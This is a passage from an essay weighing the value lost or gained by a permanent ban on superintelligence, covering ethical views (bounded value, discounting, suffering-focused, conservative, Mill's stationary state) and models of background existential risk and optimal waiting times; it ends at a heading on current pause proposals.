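One method adds up all the good and all the bad separately, applies to each sum its own curve that levels off, and then subtracts. If a small world scores 0.8 for its good and contains 1 per cent as much bad as good, its total is about 0.78. A civilisation a trillion times larger, with the same proportion of bad, reaches the ceiling on both curves and scores about zero. To score higher than the small world, it could contain at most about 15 times as much bad, despite having a trillion times as much life.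 On this version, staying small is better unless a vast civilisation could eliminate almost all suffering and injustice.

The other method subtracts the bad from the good first and applies the curve to what remains. The vast civilisation then scores close to 1, so a ban that led to common-sense utopia would lose about a fifth of the possible value. But this method has an odd consequence that Moorhouse and MacAskill call scale tipping. Under it, a future with a million galaxies of misery and a million galaxies of happiness is no better than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it a mostly great future. They conclude that only a narrow and not very plausible group of views makes a great future easy to reach.

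Their conclusion has less bearing on a ban than it seems to. They ask how many futures come close to the best one. On a linear view almost none do, and most futures with superintelligence fall short too. But a defender of a ban needs to show only that it would lead to a better world than superintelligence would on average, and that average may be far from the best. If a launch led on average to a future worth 0.5 and a ban led to one worth 0.6, the ban would be better even if launching carried no risk of extinction. On a linear view the ban is still worse, because an Earth-sized future is so small that even a very wasteful use of the galaxies would be better.

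A low score on the linear scale also doesn't mean that life would be bad. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one would be barren or hollow. Our own world with all its harm and pain removed might be worth no more than that. So people who feel no horror at common-sense utopia under a ban are not misjudging the lives in it, though a linear valuer would say they overlook the lives that never happen.

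### A small yearly discount

Discounting compounds, so even a very low yearly rate eventually reduces the value of a future year of life to almost nothing. The table shows how much such a year counts compared with one today.

| Yearly rate | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | In 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 1 part in 22,000 |
| 1% | 37% | 1 part in 21,000 | 1 part in 10⁴³ |
| 3% | 5% | 1 part in 7 trillion | 1 part in 10¹²⁸ |

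The same figures give the share of an endless, steady stream of value that falls after each date. At 0.1 per cent a year, the first ten thousand years contain all but one part in 22,000 of the total.

Discounting reduces the value of settling the nearest stars less than the value of settling distant galaxies. Suppose that ships left today at a tenth of the speed of light and that every star they reached immediately supported as many people as Earth. There are about 0.004 stars per cubic light year near the Sun, so at a 1 per cent discount rate these settlements would be worth about a hundred times as much as Earth's future. If the ships left a thousand years from now, the settlements would be worth about half a per cent as much as Earth's future. The loss from a ban on this view therefore depends almost entirely on how much superintelligence would achieve in the next few centuries. Whether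 the ban is permanent hardly matters, because at 1 per cent a 500-year ban would lose over 99 per cent as much value as a permanent one.

Discounting looks much stranger when the later people are the ones alive now. At 1 per cent a year, one death in the time of Augustus would have counted for as much as 400 million deaths today. Defenders of discounting can reply that the rate reflects people's special concern for those close to them, such as their children, and doesn't imply that distant people matter less in themselves. But that concern doesn't keep shrinking at a constant rate. Few people care less about strangers in the year 12,000 than about strangers in the year 11,000. If the weight given to future people fell to a thousandth and stayed there, a billion future years would count as much as a million undiscounted years, and the loss from a ban would still be enormous.

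Some discounting reflects the chance that nobody will be left to benefit. Bostrom notes that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1 per cent a year, or 9.5 per cent a century. If that rate held forever, humanity would last another thousand years on average, and even someone who cared equally about every generation would expect to lose little in the far future. But the rate may fall. A 1 per cent chance that people eventually reduce the yearly risk to one in a billion would alone add ten million years to humanity's expected future. Discounting for extinction therefore makes the far future negligible only if people are almost certain that the risk will stay high.

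### When more life means more suffering

Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a simple model in which the value of a future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1, so one very low score makes the total very low. With five factors drawn at random, the average future is worth only about 3 per cent of the maximum. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, which people could easily produce.

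Suffering-focused ethics starts from that possibility. It gives priority to reducing suffering over creating happiness, and in some versions no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering. The philosopher Magnus Vinding defends it in his 2020 book *Suffering-Focused Ethics*. On this view, the galaxies that a ban would leave empty are not a waste, because they would contain no suffering.

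Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, sets out the argument that expansion would make matters worse in detail in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011). He puts the chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent, leaving happiness out of the estimate. Settlers might seed other planets with wild animals, most of which would die young and painfully. Scientists might simulate evolution or warfare in enough detail for the simulated creatures to feel it. Large computing systems might rely on vast numbers of small programs that learn through something like pain.

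His main reason is scale. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. If a civilisation used all of the Sun's output to run minds, and suffering per unit of energy fell to a millionth of today's level, there would still be about two thousand times as much suffering as there is now.

Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* compares space colonisation to Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story whose happiness depends on the misery of one child, and calls even that comparison too kind. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that a misaligned AI might spread suffering through space just as humans might. Tomasik expects that even a machine with pointless goals would have reason to run experiments on creatures that can feel.

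If all this is right, permanently giving up superintelligence would be a gain, provided that it kept humanity from spreading. A ban that only slowed expansion would achieve much less. A ban would also forgo whatever help superintelligence might give to those already suffering, including the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year.

If humanity never settled space, aliens might do so instead. Tomasik gives an example in which a random alien civilisation would cause one unit of suffering by settling our part of the universe and a humane human one would cause half a unit. If there is a 50 per cent chance that humane values lose control of the human expansion, and it then causes as much suffering as the aliens would, it causes 0.75 units on average. Humanity's absence would then reduce suffering unless the chance that aliens would come instead was above 75 per cent, and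 he finds a chance that high hard to believe.

On the strict version of this view, only suffering counts, so painless extinction would be better than any future that contains a single headache. Most people treat that as a reason to reject the strict version, and many people with suffering-focused views give some weight to other values, or to other people's wish to go on living. A weaker version can still favour a ban, but it depends on the empirical claim that the worst suffering would grow with expansion. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, accepts that planning for humanity's future in space should take account of risks of vast suffering. But it argues that Torres's picture of a war-torn cosmos is unpersuasive, and that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing there.

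Another reply is that people could expand, learn more, and stop if the results were bad. Tomasik answers that this assumes future people would do the right thing. He thinks most people would use a new source of immense computing power to run more minds, some of which would suffer terribly. He nevertheless advises against fighting for a ban, because he expects that somebody would develop the technology anyway and end up with most of the world's power. He would rather let others expand into space in exchange for strong safeguards against suffering. He puts the chance that expansion would do more good than harm at roughly 30 per cent, and the compromise would help in that case too.

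### Keeping what already exists

Conservative views of value don't depend on the future being bad. G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, argued in "Rescuing Conservatism", an essay published after he died in 2009, that people have reason to keep valuable things that exist even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. He thought that someone who would swap an old college for a slightly better one cares more about the amount of value in the world than about the things that have it. He allowed that a large enough improvement could outweigh this reason, and he did not want to conserve injustice.

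On Cohen's principle, humanity doesn't have to become something greater to justify itself. If superintelligence would replace human beings, or the languages, crafts and institutions they love, there is a reason to refuse it even if the replacements would be better. But the principle applies to destroying valuable things, not to failing to create them, so it is neutral about settling a lifeless galaxy unless lifeless worlds are themselves valuable. It therefore supports a ban only to the extent that superintelligence would displace what people already have.

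Leon Kass, who chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics from 2001 to 2005, and Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, object to the urge to improve human beings without limit. Kass argued that limited time makes people take life seriously, and that a good life doesn't need to go on indefinitely. Sandel's *The Case against Perfection* (2007) is mainly about the genetic engineering of children. He thinks that parents who design a child lose the sense that human abilities are partly a gift, and with it some of their humility and solidarity with less fortunate people. He doesn't oppose medicine, because he thinks healing the sick helps natural abilities flourish.

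Neither argument is about AI, but both have implications for a ban. On Kass's view, much of what people now alive would lose is centuries of extra life that aren't worth having. On Sandel's view, a world that cures disease by other means and never redesigns its people has kept something that an enhanced world might lose. He would still count it as a loss if a ban slowed the search for cures, because he doesn't think diseases such as childhood leukaemia are gifts we should learn to appreciate.

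Bostrom and Ord proposed a test for arguments of this sort in a 2006 paper on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are merely because they are that way. Someone who thinks raising some quantity would be bad, but does not think lowering it would be good, should explain why the present level happens to be best. World life expectancy is now about 73 years and was about 32 in 1900. Someone who thinks 150 would be too long should say why 73 is better than both 150 and 32, and why a similar defence of 32 would have been wrong in 1900.

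The test doesn't show that the change is good, and Bostrom and Ord accept that there can be legitimate answers to it, such as the risk of the change, the cost of the transition, or evidence that evolution has already found the best level. A supporter of a ban who mainly worries about transition risk has such an answer. Cohen has one too, because on his view a thing's existence is itself a reason to keep it, so moving in either direction loses something. But his answer applies only to particular things, such as a person, a language or a forest, and not to an average lifespan of 73 or the absence of a certain kind of machine.

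Moorhouse, in the same discussion thread, calls a related set of views "humanity forever" views. People who hold them want the future to stay recognisably human rather than follow wherever changing values lead. He says the *Better Futures* series makes such views look less tenable than they first appear, but he considers them "not totally doomed".

### Improvement without growth

John Stuart Mill's *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) contains the best-known defence of a stationary state, in which capital and population no longer increase. Earlier economists had dreaded this state. Mill thought it would on the whole be considerably better than the life of his time, which he found full of trampling and elbowing. People would have as much room as ever for culture and for moral and social progress, and would be more likely to achieve them once they stopped thinking so much about getting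 ahead. He also thought the most populous countries already had enough people for all the benefits of cooperation and company, and he disliked the prospect of a world with no wilderness left.

On this view, forgoing 10³⁰ possible lives isn't a loss, since a larger population doesn't make a society better. The value of a future without superintelligence depends instead on whether its people could keep becoming wiser, fairer and more cultivated. The American philosopher Robert Adams, whom Bostrom quotes at length, similarly regards humanity's future as a vast shared project that includes the search for justice and knowledge, the arts, and people's hopes for their grandchildren. Bostrom infers that an existential catastrophe would end this project or drastically curtail it. Extinction would certainly end it, but a ban on one technology would leave most of it intact, though it would close off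 part of the search for knowledge.

Mill's view gives opponents of technology limited support, however. He wanted invention to continue in the stationary state, where it would shorten the working day instead of adding to the wealth of a few. A machine that did all the drudgery would suit his ideal well. His argument shows that humanity needn't fill the galaxies to live well, but it doesn't show that humanity should refuse superintelligence. He also thought that increased production was still important in poorer countries, and hundreds of millions of people remain extremely poor. Stopping growth now would leave them that way unless others shared much more. A ban on superintelligence wouldn't necessarily stop growth, though. In Jones's model, a constant population still becomes three to five times richer over a thousand years.

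Bostrom questions whether a stationary state could last. He compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stay on the launch pad or drift in space for a long time, but one that hovers will crash when its fuel runs out. He concludes that humanity should look for a sustainable path, not a state it can merely remain in for a while. Mill's defenders could reply that a society with fewer rivalries would have less to fear from its own weapons. But even the calmest society on Earth would end in about a billion years, as the Sun grows brighter. Not everyone thinks this matters. Bostrom cites the philosopher James Lenman, who argues that it is largely a matter of indifference when humanity goes extinct, as long as it isn't too soon.

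### Whose idea of potential

These alternatives bear on the definition of existential catastrophe. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that Bostrom's concept builds a contested ideal into a field of study that looks neutral. They call this ideal the techno-utopian approach, and they say it rests on total utilitarianism, which holds that more happy lives are always better; transhumanism, which values enhanced or digital beings; and strong longtermism, which gives the far future priority over the present.

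Cremer and Kemp use an example that is almost exactly a world under a permanent ban on superintelligence. Bostrom counts a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so his definition covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone soon and a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Cremer and Kemp think few people would see these as morally equivalent. They point out that only 23.6 per cent of philosophers in one survey identified as consequentialists, and that total utilitarians are a small part of that group.

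Bostrom's remark that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition answers only part of this, because in the same paper he calls stagnation and the other non-extinction outcomes "of comparable seriousness" to extinction. That judgement depends on the value of technological maturity. Bostrom supports it by saying that mature technology would plausibly produce outcomes of great value, such as astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. The views of Cohen, Mill and Tomasik all contradict or limit that claim.

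A better reply is that unpopular views can be true. Cremer and Kemp accept that representativeness doesn't settle whether a moral theory is right. They object to relying on a single unrepresentative theory when so much is uncertain and the people who hold it influence governments. They also object to Ord's more abstract definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can identify threats to something that hasn't been defined. They would separate the study of what could kill people from the ethics of what kind of society is best. A permanent ban that caused no collapse would then be a question only for ethics.

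Bostrom also defends maturity as a way of keeping options open. People may be confused about what is valuable, so they should aim for a future with more knowledge, better judgement and more power to act on them. This is a reason to avoid a ban that nobody could ever lift, but not a reason to hurry. A ban that later generations could lift preserves the option of building superintelligence, while launching it might close off the option of staying as we are.

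### Weighing the views together

Few people are certain of any of these views. Someone who gives each some credence, or degree of belief, has to combine their implications. The obvious method is to multiply the credence in each view by how much would be at stake if it were true, then add up the results.

The outcome depends on how the views are put on a common scale. One option is to assume that they agree about the value of a single good life today. A permanent ban that kept people on Earth would then lose about 10³⁰ lives on the linear view. On a bounded view with a ceiling worth 10¹⁸ lives, a ban that lost a fifth of the maximum would lose the equivalent of 2 × 10¹⁷. Even for someone with only one-in-a-trillion confidence in the linear view, its expected loss would be about five times that of the bounded view, because the stakes are so much larger on the linear view.

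Another option is to give every view the same distance between extinction and the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate it with three equally likely views, one linear and two bounded. The average score of common-sense utopia is then about 0.53. If a ban led to common-sense utopia and success led to the best feasible future, never building superintelligence would be better at any transition risk above about 47 per cent. They think this method goes wrong because it makes a view's influence depend on astronomical discoveries. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On this method, the discovery should have cut the linear view's weight by a factor of more than a billion. But learning that the universe is large seems no reason to ignore the view on which its size matters most.

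They prefer methods that give the linear view more influence, but those methods can disagree. A cautious option might have a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance each of the best future and extinction, while a bold one has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. If they give the views equal influence by scaling each one's scores to vary by the same amount across likely futures, the cautious option comes out slightly ahead. If they instead compare the views in pairs, asking what each pair agrees about, the bold option comes out far ahead.

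Critics call it fanaticism to let a minute chance of an enormous value override a near-certain ordinary good. Cremer and Kemp illustrate this with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger who claims to be a wizard promises Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised value is so large that even a minute chance he is honest gives the offer a higher expected value than keeping the wallet. Cremer and Kemp note that common ways of handling moral uncertainty tend to let total utilitarianism outweigh everything else once the future population is large enough. They suggest requiring a threshold of plausibility before a risk or claim gets much attention.

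Fanaticism also does not reliably support building superintelligence. If the size of the stakes decides, a view that sets no limit on how bad suffering can be may dominate too, and in the paper's illustration one bounded view scores the worst feasible future at −10,000. A small chance of an infinitely valuable or terrible outcome, such as a religion might describe, would also outweigh the value of the galaxies.

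Rejecting fanaticism creates problems of its own. Beckstead and the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in a 2024 paper that any way of ranking gambles has at least one of three unattractive features: it favors tiny chances of vast gains, it passes up vast gains to avoid tiny risks, or it ranks options in a circle. Cremer and Kemp themselves grant that there are good reasons to defend fanaticism. Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament avoids multiplying stakes by credence. Instead, each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain. A delegate for the linear view would readily accept a long pause, which that view counts as almost no loss, in exchange for a guarantee that the pause will end.

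A further argument from uncertainty fails to show that a permanent ban is worth avoiding for people who only half believe in the total view. Bostrom suggests that if we are unsure whether an event would be bad but sure that it wouldn't be good, we have reason to prevent it. But a ban would be a gain on some suffering-focused and bounded views, and anyone who gives those views any credence can't be sure that it wouldn't be good.

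The table compares the views, assuming that superintelligence would go well and that a ban would leave people on Earth in reasonable comfort.

| View | A ten-year delay | Never building superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Total view, linear in resources | Loses about one part in 10⁸ | Loses nearly everything |
| Person-affecting | About 22% of living people die before they can benefit | Living people lose up to about 1,360 years each |
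| Bounded value of the whole universe | As on the total view | As on the total view |
| Bounded difference made by humanity, good and bad combined first | Loses almost nothing | Loses about a fifth if the ban allows common-sense utopia, and more if the population is smaller |
| Bounded difference made by humanity, good and bad counted separately | Loses almost nothing | May be a gain, unless a vast civilisation would be almost free of bad things |
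| Discounting at 1% a year | Loses about 10% of the benefits | Loses all the benefits, nearly all of which fall in the first 500 years |
| Suffering-focused | Little effect, or a gain if the time goes into safeguards | Probably a gain if it prevents expansion into space |
| Keeping existing value (Cohen) | No loss | No loss from unsettled galaxies, and a gain if superintelligence would displace valued things |
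| Giftedness (Kass and Sandel) | Some cures come later | Little loss if medicine still advances, and perhaps a gain |
| Stationary state (Mill) | Little loss | Little loss if moral and social progress continues, though people would do more drudgery |

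## Dangers that continue if superintelligence is never built

The losses counted so far assume that people under a permanent ban would survive, but they might not. Bostrom argues that people would still face some yearly chance of catastrophe without superintelligence. He expects that chance to rise as powerful technologies other than AI appear, and thinks superintelligence could help governments avoid wars and counter new bioweapons.

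A permanent ban would spare humanity the one-off risk of the transition to superintelligence but leave it exposed to background risk every year. A yearly risk too small to notice in one lifetime can eventually make disaster nearly certain. If the yearly risk is a constant λ, the chance of surviving *t* years is e^(−λ*t*), and a civilisation lasts 1/λ years on average. At 0.1 per cent a year, the rate used in the Stern Review, about 37 per cent of civilisations would survive 1,000 years.

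### Where the yearly danger comes from

Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes contribute very little to the risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that humanity's natural extinction risk is below one in 870,000 a year. The estimate is based on the record of past natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species have lasted. At a risk of one in a million a year, a civilisation would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years. People would have plenty of time to reduce the risk further, and astronomers have already started by tracking asteroids.

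The case against a ban therefore depends on the dangers that people create. In his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026), the Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh reports Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. That includes a chance of about 10 per cent from unaligned AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics. If a ban removed all the AI risk and nothing else, about 7 per cent a century would remain, and a civilisation would have a roughly even chance of surviving 1,000 years at that rate.

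| Yearly risk | Where the figure comes from | Survive 1,000 years | Survive 10,000 years | Survive 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Stern Review | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | Practically none |
| 0.03% | Ord, engineered pandemics alone | 74% | 5% | Practically none |
| 1 in 870,000 | Upper limit on natural risk | 99.9% | 99% | 32% |
| 1 in a billion | A hypothetical safe world | Nearly all | Nearly all | 99.9% |

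Nobody has measured the human-made risks, because there is no record of past human extinctions from which to calculate a yearly chance. The 0.1 per cent figure is a convention that economists have borrowed from one another, and Ord's figures are his own careful judgement. Much of his remaining 7 per cent is an allowance for dangers nobody has foreseen.

Engineered pandemics would remain a danger without superintelligence. Leigh recounts how researchers made horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, by ordering fragments of DNA and assembling them, which took six months and cost about $100,000. Terrorists carried out 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019 but killed only nine people, and he concludes that they lacked the ability to do worse. AI may give them that ability, because language models spread specialist knowledge and biological design tools help users search for changes that make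 a pathogen more infectious. Neither requires superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence alone would leave both in use.

AI short of superintelligence might also do damage gradually. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's hypothesis that AI could slowly weaken economic and political structures until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Nuclear war adds less to the background risk of permanent ruin than its death toll suggests, because survivors might rebuild. If nuclear war had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and one such war in a hundred caused permanent ruin, the annual risk of permanent ruin from nuclear war would be 0.01 per cent.

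### When waiting becomes the larger risk

Someone who accepts that both kinds of risk matter has to decide how long to wait. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that answers this for a person who cares only about whether humanity survives in the long run. In the model, a successful launch of superintelligence ends all background risk. If the transition risk at time *t* is *p*(*t*), the chance that humanity survives the wait and then the launch is

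e^(−λ*t*) × (1 − *p*(*t*))

Each further year of research raises the second factor, and each further year of exposure lowers the first. People should keep waiting while the chance of a successful launch is growing by a larger proportion each year than λ, and launch when the two rates are equal. If research reduces the transition risk at a continuous rate *r*, that happens when

*p* = λ/(λ + *r*)

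If the transition risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its level each year, and the background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, Binder's formula puts the best time to launch at about 38 years, when the transition risk is 0.9 per cent. With the same research progress, Bostrom's person-affecting model gave a launch after 9.4 years, at a transition risk of 19 per cent. Replacing the background risk in Binder's formula with the 2.5 per cent yearly death rate from Bostrom's model also gives 19 per cent. The two answers differ only in whose deaths are counted against waiting.

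In the model, waiting longer than −ln(1 − *p*)/λ years is worse than launching today, even if research eventually removes the transition risk entirely. If the transition risk is now 50 per cent, that limit is about 700 years at a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, and about 600,000 years if only natural dangers remain. If the transition risk is 99 per cent, the limit is 4,600 years at the same 0.1 per cent background risk. So if background risk never falls, a permanent ban is the wrong choice in this model, however dangerous superintelligence is, but a ban lasting centuries may be the right one.

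Governments might launch superintelligence sooner than would be best for humanity as a whole. By the same formula, a government that put its yearly chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war at 1 per cent would accept a transition risk of about 9 per cent. If researchers then published a safety technique that cut the transition risk from 10 to 5 per cent, that government would launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1 per cent.

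The model depends on two assumptions: that background risk stays constant without superintelligence, and that superintelligence ends it. Both are open to serious doubt.

### Growing out of danger

Background risk might fall as people get richer. Aschenbrenner (2019), in an earlier paper also called *Existential Risk and Growth*, studied an economy in which yearly risk rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. As in Jones's model of AI risk, people care more about staying alive as they grow richer, so they move workers and scientists into safety. Risk rises at first and later falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, which some have found in pollution. The astronomer Carl Sagan had already called our period a "time of perils", a dangerous stage that a civilisation passes through once.

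In Aschenbrenner's simulation, which sets existential risk at 0.1 per cent a year today, humanity has a 19.3 per cent chance of long-term survival. Thirty years of faster population growth, which drives economic growth in the model, raises that chance to 20.8 per cent. Risk climbs faster at first, and for hundreds of years an observer would have good evidence that growth had made the world more dangerous. But people become rich enough to care about safety sooner, so the danger passes sooner. A boom that leaves output no higher in the long run cuts the chance of survival by 0.17 percentage points.

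In *The Risks of Stagnation*, written for the magazine Works in Progress, he argued that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". He is more cautious in his paper, where he accepts that governments probably won't spend the best amount on safety, since every country gains when another pays for it. He also finds it "surprisingly possible" that risk grows with the economy faster than safety research can offset it, in which case a catastrophe eventually happens whatever anyone does.

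The 2024 version with Trammell starts from a simpler argument, which assumes that yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then means fewer years at each dangerous level. If humanity must spend 200 years at a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, it has an 82 per cent chance of reaching safety. At twice the speed the chance is 90 per cent, and at half the speed it is 67 per cent. If technology stops for good, the risk never ends and the chance of reaching safety is zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. Yearly risk might be much lower than today, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would presumably go wrong.

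When they add a government that chooses how much to spend on safety, humanity's chance of survival from today is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by 0.7 percentage points. Both versions set today's risk at 0.1 per cent. Much of the gap between 19 and 65 per cent comes from when the danger peaks, about 25 years from now in the 2024 simulation and much later in the 2019 one. Neither number is a forecast, and nobody knows which timing is closer to the truth.

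In this model, a world can also doom itself by growing too slowly. With the parameters in the 2024 simulation, technology must grow faster than the fifth power of time for humanity to have any chance of lasting. In Jones's model of a constant population, income grows only with about the square root or cube root of time. Combining two simple models is rough, but it gives the growth argument its clearest connection to AI. A civilisation with a fixed number of human researchers might never become rich enough to make itself safe, but adding AGI researchers might allow it to.

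### A ban is not stagnation

The growth models show what happens when all technology speeds up or slows down together, but a ban on superintelligence would stop only one technology. Vaccines, disease monitoring and cheap clean energy could keep improving. 2PM's business newsletter *Strategy* (2026) therefore goes further than the models when it takes them as proof that a technological pause only lengthens exposure to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research, and that their argument is not against regulating risky technologies. Superintelligence may itself be one of the worst dangers of the time of perils, and a ban would remove that danger.

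It also matters whether danger comes from having a technology or from developing it. If each new invention carries a one-time risk and existing technology is harmless, stopping all development is the safest course, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) acknowledge. But some existing technology is dangerous, including nuclear weapons and pathogen laboratories. In the December 2025 version of their paper, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. This is a good argument against halting all progress, but not against halting only superintelligence.

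The dangerous period might also end for reasons unrelated to progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a one-year pause in science during a period when engineered pandemics could cause extinction. It assumes a fixed chance each year that the period ends, whether or not science has paused. The pause therefore spares humanity one year of the extra danger, a benefit roughly equal to the yearly extinction risk multiplied by the value of everything that would come afterwards. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, only progress can end the danger, so the same pause makes things worse. The two models make different assumptions about what would make the world safe, and neither can show which is right.

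According to a comment in the online discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, stopping now might be better than continuing if today's risk is low and the risk on the way to safety is very high. Suppose today's risk is 0.01 per cent a year, and reaching safety means living through 300 years at 1 per cent. Only 5 per cent of civilisations would get through, while a civilisation that stopped would last 10,000 years on average. Someone who cares only about the next thousand years should stop, but someone who counts all future years equally should continue if the safe period would last more than about 200,000 years, because 5 per cent of 200,000 is 10,000. The objection is therefore strong for people with limited concern for the distant future, but weak for those who think of a permanent ban as an astronomical loss.

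Wealth may not make people safer, either. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, another online discussion, a critic argues that even rich governments build dangerous weapons when they fear that rivals will conquer them. If this fear is the main source of danger, treaties would help more than growth.

People could also use a pause to reduce background risk directly. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* recommends working on every source of existential risk at once by favouring protective technologies. For pandemics, Leigh suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, testing wastewater for new pathogens, and building vaccine platforms that can adapt quickly. The world could probably do much more, since Ord estimated that it spent only about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this is a large underestimate, however, because it omits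 costs such as regulation.

In Binder's model, cutting background risk from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent a year would lengthen the best wait in the earlier example from 38 to about 60 years. The total chance of catastrophe, during the wait or at the launch, would fall from 4.6 to 0.7 per cent. This makes a long pause much more attractive, but it doesn't justify a permanent ban unless people can keep lowering the risk indefinitely.

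### Whether superintelligence would end the danger

People who survive the transition to superintelligence might still face other risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a scenario in which advanced AI does nothing to reduce existential risk and the yearly danger rises with consumption. A planner for whom the value of extra consumption falls fairly quickly would essentially never build such AI. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the same preferences save humanity because they lead people to spend their wealth on safety. Whether faster growth saves or endangers people therefore depends on whether they spend the added wealth on protection.

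The early essay *Differential technological development* reached a more hopeful result, using a simple model based on a 2008 survey of attendees at an Oxford conference on catastrophic risk. It found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce total exposure to the worst risks, provided the world avoided the dangers of AI itself.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues, by contrast, that people who think existential risk is high should put less value on reducing it, unless the danger is temporary. *Summary: High risk, low reward* (Harris, 2023) explains his argument with a simple model. If each century is worth *v* and carries a chance *r* of extinction, the future is worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. At 20 per cent a century, that is only 4*v*. Halving the risk for this century alone adds 0.5*v*. It adds the same amount if the risk starts at 2 per cent, because the cut is smaller but the future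 it protects is longer. Even removing this century's risk completely adds only *v*, the value of one century.

He thinks the reasons for expecting the danger to be temporary are weak. Settling other planets wouldn't protect people much against engineered diseases or misaligned AI. Better technology can also create risk, as an asteroid-deflection system might if armies used it. He objects to Aschenbrenner's 2019 model on the grounds that technology, not consumption, drives the worst risks. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think their 2024 version avoids this criticism because it makes risk depend on technology. It is less clear whether the new version avoids his other objection, that real governments may not behave like the model's planner.

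The same reasoning limits how much humanity could lose from a ban. If superintelligence left the risk as high as before, humanity would have a short future either way. If the risk were already very low without it, humanity would have a long future even under a ban. The table assumes that every century is worth the same, and the last column gives the transition risk below which building superintelligence is better than never building it.

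| Risk per century under a ban | Risk per century after a successful launch | Expected centuries under a ban | Expected centuries after a successful launch | Highest transition risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 4 | 4 | None |
| 20% | 10% | 4 | 9 | 56% |
| 20% | 0.0001% | 4 | 1 million | 99.9996% |
| 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 1 million | 1 million | None |

The loss from a ban is astronomical only in the third row, where the world is very dangerous without superintelligence and very safe with it. Thorstad doesn't test that possibility, and in a footnote he sets aside the idea that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage its risks. One commenter on the summary objects that this idea is the main reason people believe in a time of perils. Another, titotal, thinks it is unproven and gives the example in the second row.

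Even a short future could contain a vast number of lives, though. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, practically no civilisation would last the 50 million years it takes to reach the Virgo cluster. But if superintelligence soon made it possible to run Bostrom's 10²⁵ simulated minds around the Sun, four centuries could hold far more lives than Earth could support in a billion years. Someone who values every extra life equally would still consider the ban a vast loss. Thorstad's argument is strongest against people who expect the future's value to come from its length.

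The computer scientist Wei Dai, replying to titotal, asks what could keep the risk at 10 per cent a century forever. A civilisation near the limits of technology could build defences against every known danger and would no longer have to fear new inventions. Only a threat with no practical defence could then keep the risk high, and he puts the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20 per cent. This is a good reason to expect lasting safety eventually, but it isn't specific to superintelligence. People under a ban might build similar defences slowly, although any that relied on constant surveillance would risk tyranny. At a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year, they would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving to finish the work if it took a century, and 37 per cent if it took a thousand years.

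## How long current proposals would pause AI

In Binder's model, if background risk never falls, a permanent ban is always the wrong choice, but a halt of decades or centuries can be the right one. Nearly everyone who campaigns against superintelligence today proposes a halt that could end, and some want only to slow development. Their proposals range from six months to no time limit and differ in their conditions for resuming work.

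### From six months to no time limit

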